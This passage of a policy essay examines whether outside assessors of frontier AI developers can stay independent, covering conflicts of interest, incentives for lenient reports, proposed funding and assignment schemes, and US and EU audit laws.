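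Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so the group would survive losing this partnership, but the loss could matter far more to Faculty. A report that Claude was unsafe might damage a product that Accenture's consultants were recommending to clients, much as consulting contracts gave audit firms something to lose besides the audit fee. Faculty could still do good technical work for Anthropic, but it is hard to see how it would meet Anthropic's own standard of independence.

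Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about its autonomy, but its owners might not want to antagonise a company that could make another offer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which also had a large investment in Anthropic, led the round. One of Goodfire's part-owners could therefore gain from an unfavourable report about OpenAI. These interests might partly offset each other, but that would not make Goodfire impartial.

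Anthropic has also held talks with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it sells chips to AI developers, so it gains when they grow. Under Nvidia's ownership, Hugging Face would have a financial stake through its parent even if it held no Anthropic shares. As with Ghent's development company, its independence would depend largely on whether it still controlled its own money and decisions.

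## Which safeguards carry over to AI developers that evaluate their own systems?

The safeguards that work on factories, auditors and aircraft makers rest on conditions that people in those fields can often take for granted. When engineers back-checked Gujarat's pollution auditors, for example, the chimneys were still there ten days later and the engineers knew how to measure the smoke. Five conditions seem to matter most:

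- Someone else can measure the result again.
- There are enough qualified assessors.
- Assessors can get access without the developer's goodwill.
- Someone other than the developer can refuse approval.
- Someone punishes false reports.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Of these safeguards, repeat measurement carries over best to AI. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another assessor to run the same test on, whereas a river can't be measured in its original state after a dam floods it. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and a second assessor then sees 12 successes in 200 attempts. If the true rate were 2%, 12 or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. The second assessor may have given the model better tools or clearer instructions, so the difference wouldn't prove that the developer lied, but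 someone should find out what caused it.

Many of a developer's other claims are harder to check in this way. Nobody can cleanly repeat a survey of employees who have since discussed their answers with the company, and no test can directly confirm that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. Results also go out of date. Leading companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A test may also fail to measure what people think it measures, and a second assessor who repeats it perfectly will then get the same misleading answer.

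There are too few qualified assessors. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Many assessors also share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the people they assess. A second assessor from this group may repeat the first one's mistakes even if everyone is honest.

Outside assessors still depend mostly on AI developers' goodwill for access, but this is starting to change. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will entitle auditors of large AI developers to see all the materials they reasonably need, but each developer will choose its own auditor. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. When the Commission investigates a model, it can demand access and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

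AI does not meet the condition on approval in the United States or the EU, where developers can release a model without an outsider's agreement. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators and courts to treat an assessor's findings as evidence, not as verdicts. That is sensible, but an adverse finding will achieve little if no regulator has the power to act on it. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This would give the government a veto in extreme cases and leave other release decisions to the developer.

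Penalties for false reports are low or missing. Under the Illinois act, a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The developer in the earlier example, which expected $20 million a day from a new model, would earn back the maximum first fine in 72 minutes. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Some protection could stop developers from suing over adverse reports, but this version would also protect careless assessors.

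### Why refusing payment does not remove the incentive

METR and some other evaluators take no fee from the developers they assess. For an AI evaluator, though, V in the earlier inequality (d × V > p × L) has two parts, future fees (F) and continued access to the developer's models and staff (A). A false report then pays when

d × (F + A) > p × L

Refusing payment sets F to zero but leaves d × A on the left. Access can be worth a lot to a nonprofit, whose donors and staff may support it because it can study models that nobody else outside the company can see.

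Suppose, for example, that A is $3 million, the fees would have been worth $1 million, and an adverse report raises the chance of exclusion by 20 percentage points. An honest adverse report would then cost the evaluator $800,000 on average with fees and $600,000 without them. A false report has a 5% chance of detection, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in lost donations and reputation, an expected loss of $250,000. Even without fees, an evaluator that cared only about its own resources would therefore gain from leniency.

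An evaluator that cares only about public safety can also be tempted to soften a minor criticism this year so that it still has access to the company when a more dangerous model is built. This could even be the right decision in a single case, which makes the habit harder to resist.

In the example, the assessor no longer gains from leniency once d falls below about 8%. METR criticised Anthropic and then received better access, so d may already be that low at a developer that wants scrutiny. A legal right of access could bring d close to zero at other developers, but only if the developer can't transfer the right to someone else. In Illinois, a developer unhappy with its auditor can apparently hire another the next year, so the auditor would still risk losing both the fees and the access.

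### Seven safeguards

Random assignment carries over with changes. A lottery is simplest when assessors are interchangeable, as when any competent firm can sample a factory's smoke. Assessors of AI systems are less interchangeable, because a specialist in biological weapons may know little about computer security. An outside body would have to select assessors by skill, exclude those with conflicts of interest and draw from whoever remained. If 12 organisations qualify, but only four have the right speciality and two of those have business ties to the developer, the draw is between the remaining two. This is hardly random, but it still keeps the developer from choosing its own assessor.

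Pooled fees carry over almost unchanged, because a fund works the same way whether its money comes from textile factories or AI developers. The fund would have to drop Gujarat's flat fee, since AI assessments vary far more in size than factory visits. Pooling also doesn't secure access, so on its own it would leave the assessor in roughly METR's position.

Back-checks need changes too, but they seem the most promising of the seven safeguards for capability tests. The developer would have to keep a copy of each model it tested and a full record of the settings. The people repeating the tests would need access that did not depend on the developer or the original assessor, and nobody should know in advance which results they would check. For forecasts of risk, as in an EIA, a back-check could cover only the data and calculations.

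Functional separation also needs changes. A developer could give its testing team its own staff and budget, which is roughly what the EU's Court of Justice requires of a public authority that screens its own projects. It would also have to stop paying the team in shares, which a city's environmental officer does not receive. Even then, the executives who want the product would decide whether to release it, so separation inside a company protects the test results more than the release decision. Auditors could at least check whether the team was actually separate, since the Illinois act requires them to assess a developer's internal controls, including how much power it gives the senior staff responsible.

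Cooling-off periods work less well in a small field and will need changes. Suppose 60 people are qualified, and 36 of them recently left one of three developers, 12 from each. Excluding everyone who recently worked in the industry leaves 24. Barring people only from assessing their own former employer leaves 48 for each developer, but some of them would be assessing a competitor of a company whose shares they still own. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), former employees often can't sell their shares until some time after they leave, so they may still own them after a one-year cooling-off period. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a more direct rule, which excludes anyone who owns shares in the assessed company or has an immediate family member who does.

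Disclosure carries over unchanged, with the same weaknesses. In Illinois, the auditor's report will have to describe any conflicts of interest among the staff involved, the methods used and the information reviewed. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let an assessor conclude that there was too little evidence to judge, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

Liability does not carry over yet. Victims would have to show that a false report contributed to their harm, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Illinois does not let victims sue for violations of its act, although they can still sue under other laws.

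Liability rules can also make the problem worse if they reward the developer for a favourable certificate. In April 2025, a California bill offered developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early version of the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Either rule would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. The final law lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which seems much safer.

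### Three proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet reach the top two levels. The labels would help readers compare audits, since two auditors might both call a model safe when one had read the training records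 and the other had only the company's summary.

To protect independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting oversight board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is less definite about payment, calling for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could gain work if governments adopted the plan. Their proposal should therefore get the same scrutiny for conflicts of interest as any other, though the possible gain doesn't refute their arguments.

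Koivula and Tlaie focus on how assessors are paid. They propose an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the 2025 figures they use, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a leading company, which they compare with the average audit fee at a large listed company. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

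The plan would end the direct commercial link between developer and assessor, but it relies on companies joining. If four developers contributed $50 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest contributor would provide 42% of the fund and could threaten to leave if it disliked the assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. That might be the quickest way to start, but it would give the companies some influence over the fund's early rules.

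Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their paper concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. In their design, the process runs as follows:

- A designation body decides which organisations qualify for which kinds of work.
- Companies pay into a fund, and a separately governed administrator assigns and pays the IVOs. A company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or lack of expertise, but can't choose a replacement.
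- The IVOs bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator compares prices only among plans that are technically good enough.
- If a company refuses access to something, it must propose an alternative. An arbitration authority then makes a binding decision.
- The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
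- The designation body later checks a sample of assessments, some of them chosen at random, and can suspend or remove a poor assessor.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could block. This proposal resembles the Gujarat experiment more than the other two do, because it changes who chooses the assessor, who pays them and who checks their work. It also addresses assessors' access, which matters more in AI than it did at the factories.

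The main weakness of the paper's proposal is that most of these institutions do not exist. The paper also wants IVOs to assess everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring and screening job applicants, because these harm people more often than catastrophes do. That reason is fair, but assessing these uses would spread a small pool of assessors more thinly. An administrator that assigned most of the work would also become powerful, and would need protection from companies and politicians seeking to influence it.

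### What the law requires

The Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It covers companies that train very large models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, such a company must hire an auditor every year. The auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

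The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. It also does not require the state to approve the auditor or the company to change auditors after some years. The company must publish the report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. The act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to the redacted version.

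The audit is also narrow. The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A company that closely follows a weak framework could therefore pass an audit that a company with an ambitious framework might fail. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may welcome scrutiny, or they may expect the audits to be manageable.

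New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and does not require annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The act therefore requires no outside assessor whose independence it could protect.

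California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate assessors but do not require AI developers to hire any. The first, whose final text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company may not control the IVO that assesses it, but may pay it reasonable market rates if the amount does not depend on the result.

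The second law creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't do audits required by state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors with a conflict of interest must decline the work. The state can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the attorney general, which goes some way towards punishing false reports. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final digest describes only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

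The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one they have already shown to be acceptable, or if they search for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any. The developer chooses the evaluators, so it largely controls whether the search succeeds.

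In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and fear it will devalue independent verification.

| Proposal or rule | Status | Who selects the assessor | Who pays |
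|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | The company, under standard terms meant to prevent shopping | The company for now; alternatives to be explored |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Proposal | An independent fund | Developers, through the fund |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal | A fund administrator | Companies, through a compulsory fund |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
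| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers; criteria by 2028 | The party that wants an assessment | The assessed party may pay |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Not the state, which only keeps the register | Normally the client |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | No audit required | No audit required |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer | Normally the developer |
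| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | The company |

None of these laws or voluntary rules stops developers from choosing their own assessors. The Illinois and California laws ban pay that depends on the assessment's result, but, as with the similar ban for inspection bodies, the assessor still hopes to be hired again.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments every six months by independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. The department also promotes the AI industry and made the government's investment in Intel, so the licensing office would need autonomy from the rest of the department.

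### Secrecy, speed and scarce expertise

Developers object that outside assessors could leak trade secrets, or details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. The risk increases with the number of assessors. If each organisation with access has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two organisations and 18% with ten. That is a good reason to vet assessors and limit their number, but not to let the developer choose them, because assessors can work under the same security rules whether a fund or the company appoints them.

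Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The Illinois act lets a developer keep all the material on its own premises and forbid copying and note-taking. The restriction on copying seems reasonable, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend an adverse finding if the company disputed it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the body that oversees the assessors and a shorter statement to the public. Someone with no stake in the results could then check whether the company had redacted secrets or only embarrassing results.

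The objection from speed is stronger. If a developer releases a model every two months, a yearly audit would cover about six models, most of them already in use. A separate two-week check before each release would take up almost a quarter of the time between models and, for the developer in the earlier example, delay $280 million in sales. It would also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors did not have to wait.

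Much of this delay is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, infrequently, and covering the rest with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Assessors already inside the company could also begin testing while a model is being trained. Some checks would still take time, because a new model can have abilities that nobody saw in earlier versions. A law that applied to every large developer would spread the burden evenly within its territory, but it could not bind competitors abroad.

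Scarce expertise is the most serious practical problem. A coalition that included California's Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the state's auditor law premature because standards and qualified auditors were lacking, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. A sudden legal requirement could fill the market with firms that only complete checklists. Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, share this concern.

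The shortage of assessors is a good reason to phase in the requirements, starting with a few large developers and the claims that assessors already know how to test. Kalkar and colleagues would license assessors for specific kinds of work, allow them to form teams, and use part of the fund to train new ones. But the shortage doesn't justify letting developers choose their own assessors. The same few experts could do the same assessments if someone else assigned them. An outside body could also send them first to the models that seemed most dangerous, which may not be the ones whose developers are most eager to invite them.
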